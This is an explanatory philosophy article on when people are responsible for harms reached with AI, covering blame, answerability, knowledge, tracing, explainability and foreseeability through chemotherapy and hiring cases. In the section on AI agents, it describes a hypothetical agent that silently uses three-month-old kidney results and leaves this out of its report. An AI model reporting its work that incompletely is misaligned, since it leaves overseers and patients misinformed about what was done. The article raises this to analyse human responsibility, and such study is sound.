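# Human responsibility for outcomes reached with AI: knowledge, foreseeability and values

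## What it means to be responsible for an outcome reached with AI

Responsibility for outcomes reached with artificial intelligence is a topic in moral philosophy and law that concerns when a person can fairly be blamed, or owe an explanation or compensation, for a harm to which an AI system contributed. Most of its concepts come from the study of moral responsibility, where philosophers separate causing a harm from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but her blameworthiness is in doubt if she had no reason to expect it. Many people who use AI systems are in something like her position. Doctors, judges and recruiters act on outputs whose derivation they cannot follow, and some people hand whole tasks to software and look at the result afterwards.

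In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor treating a man for cancer uses a decision-support system, an AI system that informs or advises the person who makes the final decision. The system computes a recommended dose of chemotherapy from his weight, blood results and kidney function. She reads and accepts the recommendation, then signs the prescription. The dose is too high and leaves him with lasting nerve damage. The case leaves open several questions that matter to different kinds of responsibility: whether she checked the dose or had time to, whether anyone could have expected this kind of error, what trade-off between survival and side effects the developer built into the recommendation, and whether the dose would have changed if she had objected.

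### Blame, explanation and ownership

The patient might ask who is to blame for his injury, who owes him an explanation, and whose decision the dose really was. Philosophers use a separate word for each. Accountability means being open to blame, sanction or a duty to make amends for conduct or its outcome. Answerability means being open to a demand to explain and justify one's conduct, whether or not one is to blame. Attributability means that a decision is one's own because it expresses one's value judgements.

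The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), in reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had criticised theories on which a person is responsible for whatever comes from her own values. She thought that tracing a bad act to someone's values is a fairly superficial judgement if a terrible childhood gave her those values. Watson answered that such a judgement can go deep because it reveals what a person cares about, but he agreed that holding someone to account is a further step. It involves making demands on people and treating them badly when they fall short, and bad treatment raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argued that answerability is a third conception of responsibility, distinct from both.

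A person can be responsible in one of these three senses but not in another. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), which applies the distinction to decision-support systems, mentions a manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision. It also mentions a user who relied on an opaque system and cannot satisfactorily explain the result, but may still deserve blame for carelessness. If the doctor in the chemotherapy case would never have risked that much nerve damage for a slightly better chance of survival, the dose reflected somebody else's priorities, but it is still fair to ask her why she signed.

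Zeiser defines "answerability" as an agent's ability to explain and justify her conduct, so a doctor who can say only that the system recommended the dose falls short of it. The word can also mean being open to the demand for an explanation and justification, in which case the doctor is fully answerable but has a poor answer. The second usage seems better here, because under the first a hospital could make its staff less answerable by buying software that nobody understands.

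Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, uses an example to show how answerability relates to blame. A man tells his neighbour that he has driven into the neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him straight away, but can expect an account. The man might be justified because he swerved to avoid a child, or excused because the steering failed although he had maintained the car conscientiously. Either reply averts blame while admitting that he had something to answer for. If an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel, he could deny that he had anything to answer for. Duff holds that answerability creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer defeats. Like the driver just after the collision, the doctor can be expected to give an account but should not be blamed straight away.

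Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, argues that there is only one kind of responsibility, answerability, rather than three. Smith observes that severe obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of a person's conduct, yet nobody would call someone they knew had it a coward for staying indoors, because she is not answerable for the fear. For Smith, accountability is just answerability where someone has violated an obligation. A husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every year and a husband who cheats on her deserve very different reactions, but only because cheating is a much worse failing.

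Smith may well be right about people who act on their own evaluation of the reasons, but part of the doctor's evaluation came with the software. Smith could reply that the doctor's decision to trust the system was itself a judgement, and that she must answer for it. She must, but someone still has to answer for how survival was weighed against nerve damage. So the patient's questions can have different answers even if they all rest on a single concept.

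### Control and knowledge

The traditional account of when blame is fair has two parts, both already in Book 3 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. People pardon what is involuntary, and an act is involuntary through force or through ignorance. Force means that the cause lies outside the person and she contributes nothing, as when the wind carries her off. Sailors who throw cargo overboard in a storm are under pressure, but Aristotle counts their act as closer to voluntary because they could have chosen not to do it. Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particulars of the act, such as what one is doing, to whom and with what, but not when it concerns right and wrong in general. For the act to count as involuntary, the person must also regret it. In one of Aristotle's examples, which is close to the chemotherapy case, someone kills a man by giving him medicine meant to save him.

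Philosophers usually treat two conditions as each necessary for moral responsibility and together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires the right kind of power over one's action and its outcome, and the epistemic condition requires that one knew, or should have known, what one was doing and what might follow. The epistemic condition includes "should have known" because ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for it, which philosophers call culpable ignorance. Some philosophers think knowledge is itself a component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

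John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives one of the most influential modern accounts of the control that responsibility requires, which they call guidance control. The process that produces the action must be the agent's own, and it must respond to reasons, meaning that if there had been good reasons to act differently, it would have led her to do so in at least an intelligible range of cases. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because she would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. The account does not require that the agent could have acted otherwise. A doctor who reads each AI recommendation and would have rejected an absurd one easily passes the test, but it is harder to say whether a doctor who has fallen into clicking "accept" on whatever appears does.

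Even then, the doctor controlled whether she signed, but not what happened to the patient's nerves. Holding her responsible for the injury requires a further principle. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio proposes that responsibility for an act carries over to what the act causes, provided the person also meets the epistemic condition. The doctor's responsibility for the injury then derives from her responsibility for the signature. This makes what she is responsible for depend partly on luck, because a colleague who signs just as carelessly when the recommendation happens to be right injures nobody. Andrew Khoury concludes from such cases that people are blameworthy only for what they will, never for what results. His position leaves the patient's injury out of any judgement about blame, which most people would find hard to accept.

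Duff uses the example of a valuable vase to show why blame should require both conditions. A visitor knocks it over because a running child slams into him, or because someone has just put it behind the door that he opens. He is part of the cause in both cases, but it would be wrong to blame him in either. Duff gives two reasons, both about criminal law. Punishment is a burden, and people should face it only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Conviction is also a condemnation, and it is unjust to condemn someone who did nothing to deserve it. Both reasons also apply to blame outside the courts, at least where blame damages a person's reputation or loses her a job.

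One serious dissenting view is that blame is a tool for shaping future conduct, so blaming the doctor makes sense if it leads other doctors to check their doses. The trouble is that, on this view, blaming people known to be innocent can also make sense if it is useful enough. Another serious dissent comes from philosophers, including Smith, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as attributionists. They hold that a person is accountable for any act or attitude that reflects her judgements, even if it was not under her control. For them, the important fact about the doctor would be what her signature showed about her regard for the patient.

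### Duties, blame and the law

"Responsible" can also mean having a duty, and this use causes trouble. *Hart on Responsibility* retells the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" means that he had a duty to keep them safe, and the second means that he caused the loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses the word in the duty sense when it says that a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. When something goes wrong, people usually start looking for someone to blame where such a duty was breached, but the breach does not show that they have found the right person.

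In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) treat a moral duty, or at least a general standard of care, as necessary but not sufficient for moral accountability. They also propose tests for whether a duty was reasonable to assign: it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose a hospital told a doctor to verify every recommended dose but gave her only a minute per patient. If she misses one, she has failed in her duty, but the duty was unreasonable, and some of the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

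Legal liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. Duff notes that a person who breaks a vase through carelessness is morally responsible for the damage, but the English offence of criminal damage requires intention or recklessness. English law also makes it an offence to let polluting matter into controlled waters even if one could not reasonably have known that one was doing so, and Duff thinks convictions on that basis are unjust. Civil law has its own fault standard, negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, but compensation need not depend on fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually think a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase owes the owner something, even though he is not to blame. The conditions for blaming the doctor or the hospital therefore need not be the same as those for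 making one of them pay compensation.

### What the AI does, and who stands behind it

Much also depends on what the system was doing. Zeiser distinguishes descriptive systems, which supply information, from prescriptive ones, which recommend a course of action, and sets both apart from agent-like systems that act on someone's behalf. The chemotherapy case can take any of these forms:

| Kind of AI help | In the hospital | What the doctor decides |
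|---|---|---|
| Information | The system estimates kidney function | The dose, using the estimate |
| Recommendation | The system proposes a dose | Whether to accept it |
| Delegated action | An AI agent adjusts the infusion overnight | Whether to start the agent, and with what limits |

Here, an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many actions without approval for each one. Zeiser thinks that agent-like systems mainly raise problems of accountability, since nobody supposes that every movement of a robot is a human's act, whereas decision support threatens attributability, because a human does decide but perhaps not based on her own values. The distinction between information and recommendation also matters in practice. Porter and colleagues describe the worry that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation will become a "liability sink", bearing all the legal liability although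 the system was at fault. They cite a proposal that, until product liability law changes, hospitals use only tools that present information without making recommendations.

People other than the doctor may also be responsible. The developer builds the system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use (here the hospital), and the user is the person who works with it. Most current views do not hold the AI system itself responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility presupposes. Porter and colleagues exclude them because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The question is then which humans are responsible, and there may be a great many of them.

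The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is a precedent from medicine. It gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator tended to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because she saw so many and most were harmless. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. This does not mean nobody was responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently. But cases like this are why some philosophers fear responsibility gaps, in which someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions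 for responsibility.

Whether there is such a gap depends on which kind of responsibility the conditions are for, and the accounts disagree about this. Porter and colleagues make control and knowledge conditions of attributability, and attributability a precondition of accountability, so on their account a harm is not even morally attributable to a doctor who could not have foreseen it. For Zeiser, attributability depends on values, and the doctor might fail that test even if she knew the dose was risky. Duff would have her answer for the injury even if it was an accident and she was not at fault. These disagreements are only partly about words. The remaining question is which conditions are necessary for blaming her, which for demanding an explanation, which for calling the decision hers, and which for making someone pay. The candidates are what she knew, what she could foresee, whose values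 the dose expressed and what she could have changed.

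## What the decision-maker has to know

The doctor in the chemotherapy case did not know the dose was too high. Whether that excuses her depends on which facts she needed to be aware of and why she was unaware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic condition lists four things a person may need to be aware of before others can blame her for an outcome: what she is doing, its consequences, its moral significance and the alternatives open to her. In the entry's main example, John presses a wall button in a fitness centre and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and he is not to blame for the broken arm unless he should have known.

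### What she needs to be aware of

Any act fits many descriptions, and a person can know what she is doing under one but not under another. The doctor knew that she was signing a prescription and accepting a recommendation, but not that she was giving a patient an overdose, which is the description that matters for blaming her for his injury. Many people who act on AI outputs likewise know their act under the description on the screen, but not under the one that turns out to matter morally.

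Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's beliefs about the consequences must be for her to be responsible for them. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require her to have believed that harm of exactly this kind might follow, while others such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general belief that someone might come to harm. The doctor easily meets the general requirement, because she knew that chemotherapy drugs are toxic and presumably that software makes mistakes. She meets the specific one only if it occurred to her that this prescription might damage this man's nerves.

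Awareness of moral significance also has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version requires the person to believe that her act is wrong. The weaker one requires only that she be aware of the features that make it wrong, whatever she thinks of them. The difference matters for someone raised to believe that cruelty is acceptable, but it probably matters less for most users of AI systems. A recruiter who follows a biased ranking usually knows that discrimination is wrong but doesn't know that the ranking discriminates.

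Neil Levy argues that blame is appropriate only if the person believed that she had alternatives and understood their significance. The doctor could have recalculated the dose, asked a pharmacist or started lower. If she wrongly believed that the hospital forbade staff to override the system, blame would be inappropriate on Levy's view, even if the system had an override button. Carolina Sartorio, however, thinks that a person can be blameworthy even if she believes she could not have done otherwise, provided that this belief plays no part in her deliberation.

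Coeckelbergh adds knowledge of the instrument one is using, an item on Aristotle's list that later philosophers have mostly dropped. A judge who bases a decision on a risk score without knowing how the system produced it is, in a sense, ignorant of what she is doing. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a person has to know about an instrument. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work, but we don't think this excuses them when they run someone over.

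None of this requires certainty, or even knowledge in the strict sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers in this debate tend to treat ignorance as the lack of a true belief. Gideon Rosen's example of a poisoner shows why. Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling would-be murderers sugar instead, puts it in his wife's tea and kills her. He had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic, but he is no less to blame. Similarly, a doctor who believed that a dose was too high and signed anyway could not excuse herself by saying she had no proof.

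### When ignorance is no excuse

Whether ignorance is culpable depends on how it came about. *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's thesis on doctors' use of opaque systems, compares two reasons why a doctor might not know how to cure a patient: nobody has discovered a treatment yet, or the doctor was not paying attention when the subject came up in medical school. Only the inattentive doctor is to blame, because he could reasonably have avoided his ignorance. Philosophers say that blame for the present harm derives from, or "traces back" to, the earlier failure. Holly Smith calls that failure a "benighting act", because it leaves the person in the dark.

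Suppose that the hospital held a training session on the dosing system, that the trainer warned of errors in patients with poor kidney function, and that the doctor skipped it. Her patient had poor kidney function. To trace blame for his injury back to the missed session, one has to establish four things:

1. She was free to attend. This matters because people cannot simply decide what to believe, so the control has to lie in something they did or failed to do.
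2. Her absence is the reason she did not know about the errors.
3. It was wrong of her to stay away.
4. She is to blame for staying away.

The tracing can fail at any of these points. If a patient's cardiac arrest kept her on the ward, she did nothing wrong by missing the training. If the developer had not yet discovered the weakness, the training would not have covered it, and she would have been just as ignorant had she attended. Someone could still criticise her for skipping the training, but that failure did not cause her ignorance, so it cannot make her blameworthy for the injury. The same holds for checks at the time of signing. If the fault appears only with a rare combination of inputs, and neither the documentation nor any colleague could have alerted her to it, then she had no way to discover it, and her ignorance cannot be traced to any fault of hers.

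This excuse is available more often when the decision-maker has no independent way to check the AI's output. Oncologists have standard formulas for many drugs, so the doctor could probably have caught the overdose with a few minutes' arithmetic. A radiologist whose system responds to patterns that no human can see in a scan has no comparable check.

A harder problem is what makes her blameworthy for the earlier failure. If blame always requires awareness, she is to blame for skipping the session only if she knew that doing so was wrong and might leave her ignorant of something important. If she did not know this, her blame must trace back to a still earlier failure, and so on. Zimmerman and Rosen conclude that the chain must end in an act that the person did while fully aware that it was wrong. Such acts seem to be rare, and it is hard for others to tell whether one occurred. On this view,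 a doctor who skipped the session because she assumed it would be about passwords would be blameless, and so would most people who cause harm in ignorance.

Most philosophers think this argument fails, but they disagree about why. Alexander Guerrero holds that awareness of a risk is enough for blame, so a doctor who suspected that the session might matter is already to blame. William FitzPatrick allows the tracing of blame to stop at vices such as laziness, overconfidence and dismissiveness, even if the person does not see them as vices, provided that others could reasonably have expected better of her. George Sher and others do not require awareness at all. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car for what she expects to be a few minutes, gets caught up in a dispute at her children's school and forgets about the dog for hours. She had no ill will towards the dog and did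 not knowingly take a risk, but she could and should have remembered.

Levy objects to FitzPatrick that a dismissive person sees no reason to inquire, so it is not reasonable to expect her to. This objection has some force for a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods fair, but much less for a doctor who was trained to check doses and can see for herself why. Mishra also favours stopping at what one could reasonably expect of a person. A doctor who was properly taught to use a system and still misuses it out of ignorance is clearly culpable. A doctor who would have had to work out the right use alone is less culpable, because that task is far outside a doctor's expertise. For professionals, this seems the best place to stop. It also means that a hospital that gives its staff too little training cannot then blame them for not knowing.

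### The argument that she needs the system's reasons

So far, the doctor has been unaware of a particular error. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who decides with an unexplained recommendation often lacks something more basic. They discuss the responsibility, in the sense of accountability, of the "human in the loop", who receives a system's recommendation and makes the final decision herself.

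Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager, who rejects April, a Black applicant, on a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, and his ignorance is not his fault. On their account, he is therefore not responsible for the discrimination, either directly or through some earlier failure.

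In a fuller version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among the best three. She has good grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and some time working abroad. The system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased or faulty. It may also have picked up something that Herbert missed, for example that applicants with her particular combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and he cannot tell which of these is true. The argument then runs as follows:

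1. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know it under the descriptions that matter.
2. If a system contradicts her inconclusive judgement and she has no explanation, she cannot tell which of them is mistaken.
3. Whichever way she decides, her choice is then arbitrary. Herbert cannot know whether he is wronging April by excluding her or harming his company by keeping her in.
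4. So she is not directly responsible for the decision under those descriptions.
5. If she had the system's reasons, she could compare them with her own and settle the disagreement.
6. In many such cases, then, she can bear direct responsibility only if she has a suitable explanation.

Baum and colleagues argue that cases where a person and a system disagree matter even if the two mostly agree. In their view, the system's recommendation is pointless if it agrees with Herbert or if his own reasons are conclusive anyway. It can improve his decision only if it disagrees with him when he is open to changing his mind, and that is when the lack of an explanation undermines his responsibility. The first claim looks overstated, because a second opinion that confirms a diagnosis can let a doctor stop testing and start treatment. But the second claim is enough to make disagreement important.

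The kind of explanation also matters, because Herbert's assessment of April may differ from the system's on the facts, such as how much experience she has, or on how much those facts matter and whether they favour her. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system therefore gives the degree no weight and also treats the bribe as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, also discounts the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he cannot tell whether the bribe counted against her or merely cancelled the value of the degree. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations that state which considerations the system relied on, what role each one played and how much weight it had.

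The weakest step is probably the move from an arbitrary choice to a lack of responsibility. Herbert does know that he cannot tell who is right. That matters because, as Guerrero points out, people who are unsure whether an act will harm someone often have a duty to hold back. A doctor who thinks a recommended dose looks high, cannot see why the system recommended it, and signs anyway is knowingly risking harm to the patient when she could have called the pharmacist. Baum and colleagues could reply that this makes her responsible for taking a risk, but not for giving an overdose. That may be enough for the injured patient. It would be less satisfying for April, who complains that somebody discriminated against her, not that somebody was careless with her application.

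### Whether a good track record is enough

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. They rely on evidence that it is effective and on knowledge of its risks. If this is acceptable for a drug, it is not obvious why a doctor who knows how often a dosing system is right should also need to know how it arrives at its answers.

Mishra argues that doctors can justifiably rely on opaque systems without explanations. The thesis draws on a 2019 meta-analysis of medical imaging by Liu and colleagues. In studies that tested systems and clinicians on the same new images, the best systems detected 87% of disease cases and correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy ones, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the best clinicians. If a doctor and a system are about equally reliable, a disagreement between them resembles one between two competent colleagues,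 which philosophers already have theories for handling. Under one theory, a doctor who puts the probability of a disease at 0.3 and learns that an equally good judge puts it at 0.7 should move to 0.5. Under others, she may keep her own view or should weigh both opinions by their reliability. She can apply any of these theories without knowing the system's reasons, so her decision need not be arbitrary.

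This is a good reply to the third step of the argument, and Baum and colleagues concede in a note that a track record can sometimes settle the matter. They add that it will not help if both records are equally good, or if nobody can measure success. The second limit seems more serious. Hospitals can measure toxicity and whether a tumour shrank, but a company rarely finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

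An AI system's high success rate can mislead a decision-maker about whether to trust a particular output. Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, with only an image classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog and not a wolf. The classifier has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to use snow to identify wolves. Its success rate holds for similar pictures but means little for a wolf photographed on grass. The success rate doesn't reveal this problem, but an explanation that highlighted the snow would expose it at once. Babushkina concludes that people who decide with AI have an obligation to evaluate their reasons for believing its outputs.

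A defender of the drug comparison can accept all of this. Trial results also hold only for patients like those in the trial, and a drug that is safe for adults may harm children. Medicine deals with this mostly through further trials, restrictions on use and monitoring of side effects, and much less by waiting to understand the mechanism. The doctor then needs to know how accurate the system is for patients like hers, not how accurate it is on average. Mishra similarly recommends using the narrowest group for which figures exist, and gives the example of a doctor who uses a system for diagnosing childhood diseases on older patients without realising that they fall outside its scope.

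She also needs a realistic idea of how accurate she is and a view on how much weight to give the system when it disagrees with her. Doctors seldom have figures for their own accuracy. Mishra observes that a doctor who simply goes with her own diagnosis has taken a position on both questions, even if she has not thought about them.

So for dosing, knowing how reliable the system is for the right patients can probably take the place of knowing its reasons. This works much less well for wrongs that accuracy does not measure. A hiring system could predict job performance well on the whole and still mark down Black women, and Baum and colleagues note that bias can stay hidden in overall statistics that look unproblematic. Herbert could know the system's exact success rate and still not know that he was discriminating against April.

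### Explanations in practice, and who should get them

Even where reasons would help, the person has to be able to get them and use them well. Many explanation methods do not describe what the original system did. LIME, a widely used one, builds a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar inputs and then explains the simpler model. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin argue that such explanations can mislead, and prefer systems simple enough for people to follow directly. It is disputed whether such systems are less accurate.

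People may also respond badly to explanations. Mishra cites a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which explanations sometimes led doctors to rely too little on decision-support systems and make errors as a result. The study is a reason not to assume that explanations improve decisions, but a single study of older software cannot show whether they help people catch the errors of current systems, which can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. A direct test would give comparable groups of doctors the same correct and incorrect recommendations, with explanations for only some of the groups, and compare their final decisions. Mishra complains that almost all the medical studies tested systems and doctors separately instead of measuring how well they did together.

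Coeckelbergh argues that explanations matter even if they do not improve decisions, because responsibility also involves the people a decision affects, who can rightly ask why it went as it did. For example, a defendant who gets a longer sentence because of a risk score is entitled to an answer from the judge. This duty to answer, called answerability, falls on the human decision-maker, and the system only has to be transparent enough for her to give a proper answer. She does not have to give a complete causal history, which people do not normally give or expect when they explain themselves. She has to pick out what the other person wants and needs to know, and Coeckelbergh suggests that developers ask those affected what that is.

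A track record is sometimes an adequate answer. A psychiatrist can honestly tell a patient that nobody fully understands lithium but that trials show it helps, and many patients will accept that. The doctor in the chemotherapy case might explain her trust in the dosing system in a similar way. But if April asks why she did not get the job, telling her that the system is usually right does not answer her question.

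### What an AI agent leaves out

The doctor and Herbert have the relevant file in front of them, but someone who hands a task to an AI agent often learns what happened only from the agent's own report. If that report leaves out an obstacle, such as a missing file, she may lack the most basic item on the list, awareness of what she is doing.

Suppose the doctor asks an agent to collect a patient's latest kidney results and work out a dose. The latest results are missing, so the agent uses a set from three months earlier and does not mention it. She wrongly believes that she is prescribing on current results. The agent's reasons might look faultless, since the calculation is correct for the numbers it used. She also could not tell from the agent's general track record that this was one of the bad cases.

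She might still be to blame for her ignorance. She could have checked the date on the results in a few seconds, and if the hospital had warned her that the agent might leave out such problems, she has little excuse for not checking. Without a warning, responsibility traces more naturally to anyone who knew the agent did this and put it on the ward anyway.

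## What harm the decision-maker could have foreseen

Even if the doctor in the chemotherapy case has the patient's current kidney results and knows how often the dosing system is right, she cannot tell which of its recommendations will be wrong. According to one influential argument, this means that neither she nor the people who built the system are responsible for the resulting harm, because it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for what nobody could have predicted.

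### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made this argument about machines that go on learning while people use them. He starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and this puts her in control of it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody's understanding of how to use a candle allows for explosions. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement:

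1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had control over it.
2. To have control, she must be able to predict what the machine will do, because otherwise she cannot choose between courses of action knowing the relevant facts.
3. The manufacturer cannot predict what a learning machine will do, because the machine changes its own rules in response to surroundings that the manufacturer does not control.
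4. The operator cannot predict it either. No manual can list what the machine will do, and it often works too fast, or with too much information, for anyone to supervise it.
5. So it is not fair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias adds that such machines are bound to make mistakes, because learning by trial and error involves trying things that turn out badly, and that society is unlikely to give up the machines. He calls the result a responsibility gap, and philosophers have since argued about whether the gap exists.

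In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building, and one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great financial cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle close to the minimum, but could not have predicted that this man would be left waiting. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

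Another example is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms, which can cost healthy people money and cause them great distress. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone clearly knew the system's limitations beforehand. He may be right, but the case is an odd one to use in an argument about unpredictability. The programmer knew there would be false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers, so if he is blameless, it is because that was a good choice.

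### Particular errors and kinds of error

The second premise does not specify how precise the prediction has to be. In a footnote on statistical prediction, Matthias writes that knowing that 97% of elevators work within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility. This is a very demanding standard. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy motorway has no guarantee of hitting a car either, but is still responsible if a brick hits one.

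Consider a hospital whose dosing system makes 10,000 recommendations a year. Tests have shown that 1% of them are dangerous, and staff catch 80% of the dangerous ones:

- 10,000 recommendations × 1% = 100 dangerous ones
- 100 × 80% = 80 that staff catch
- 100 − 80 = 20 that reach patients

In January, anyone with these figures could expect about 20 patients to be harmed that year, though nobody could know which ones. If the errors are independent of one another, the number will fall between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years, and the chance of a year without any is roughly one in 500 million. Real errors probably cluster. For example, if the software misreads the units that one laboratory uses, it may do so for every patient whose blood went there. The yearly total would then vary more widely, but the harm would still be foreseeable.

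How much someone can foresee also depends on how many recommendations they are involved in. A doctor who signs 200 a year has about a one in three chance of letting at least one dangerous dose through. For the hospital, some injuries are practically certain, and a developer that sells the system to 50 such hospitals can expect about 1,000 injuries a year. The developer knows nothing about the individual patient but can best predict the total. This is a good reason not to start with the doctor when asking who should have foreseen the harm.

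A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), makes a similar point with a driver who has epilepsy. He has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure and did not know it was coming, but when he chose to drive he knew that he might have one and that it might cause an accident. The chapter treats the owner of a self-driving car in the same way. She cannot know when or where it will crash, but she knows, or should know, that such a car can hit a cyclist. On this view, her responsibility depends on what she could foresee when she decided to use the machine, and Matthias's second premise requires too much. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

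### How much detail foresight needs

It is not obvious how broadly to define the kind of harm a person must be able to foresee. This question arises in the debate about tracing blame back to an earlier choice. *The Trouble with Tracing* (Vargas, 2005) argues that people often seem responsible for things they could not have foreseen when they made that choice. In one example, Jeff decides at 15 to become a jerk because jerks seem to have more success with girls. As a middle-aged manager, he lays off long-serving employees in a rude and callous way, without giving it any thought. He seems responsible for this, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen it.

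Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether an outcome was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. The young Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those people on that day in that way, and he probably couldn't be expected to foresee firing anyone. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly, and they think this is enough to make him responsible. People who choose to get drunk are likewise responsible for what they do next, although they don't know what it will be.

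The doctor's case allows a similar range of descriptions:

| Description of the harm | Could she have foreseen it? | What could she have done about it? |
|---|---|---|
| This man's nerves suffer because the system misreads his kidney result | No | Nothing specific to him |
| A patient with poor kidney function gets too high a dose | Yes, if she knew or should have known of such errors | Recalculate the dose for patients like him |
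| The software harms someone | Yes | Very little, short of not using it |

How a harm is described can therefore decide the verdict. *Foreseeability Conventions*, a law review article, reports a long-standing complaint that courts can make almost any consequence look foreseeable by describing it in general terms, or unforeseeable by describing it in detail. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects that AI developers may favour detailed descriptions and call a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of causes was new.

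A sensible rule is to require foresight only in as much detail as a careful person would have needed to act differently. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recalls a court case in which a rat caught fire and set off an explosion where someone was using gasoline for cleaning. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but keeping gasoline away from flames was the precaution against this fire and every other way of starting one like it. Similarly, the doctor does not need to foresee why the system will go wrong if recalculating the dose would expose the error whatever its cause. The rule also counts against Matthias's elevator manufacturer, who could have set a maximum waiting time without knowing who would be waiting or what he would miss.

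The rule also excludes descriptions that are too general. A notice on the screen that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every recommendation, so it doesn't help the doctor decide which ones to check. If such a notice were enough to make an overdose foreseeable, developers could shift the blame for any error to users by displaying one.

### What "reasonably foreseeable" adds

Foreseen harm is harm the decision-maker expected. Foreseeable harm also includes harm she could have expected but did not. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, defend reasonable foreseeability as a moral standard and illustrate its limits with two examples. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility for the injury by refusing to think about where the rock will land. But suppose an evil being has built a machine that kills a random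 stranger whenever a certain man takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If the man has never heard of the machine, he is not to blame for a death his breathing causes.

The standard protects even people who have done something wrong. Holly Smith imagines a secretary who reads a spy novel instead of surveying her colleagues' blood types, which her boss wants for his daughter's science project. A colleague then has an accident and bleeds to death because the paramedics don't know his blood type. The secretary should have been doing the survey, and it would have saved him, but no one could have expected that skipping it would cause a death.

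"Reasonably foreseeable" could mean foreseeable by an average competent person or by this particular person. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, argues for the second reading where blame is at issue, because blame depends on the abilities of the person blamed. A newly qualified doctor may be unable to foresee a drug interaction that any experienced oncologist would think of at once. If so, it is better to ask why she was prescribing without supervision than to blame her for missing it.

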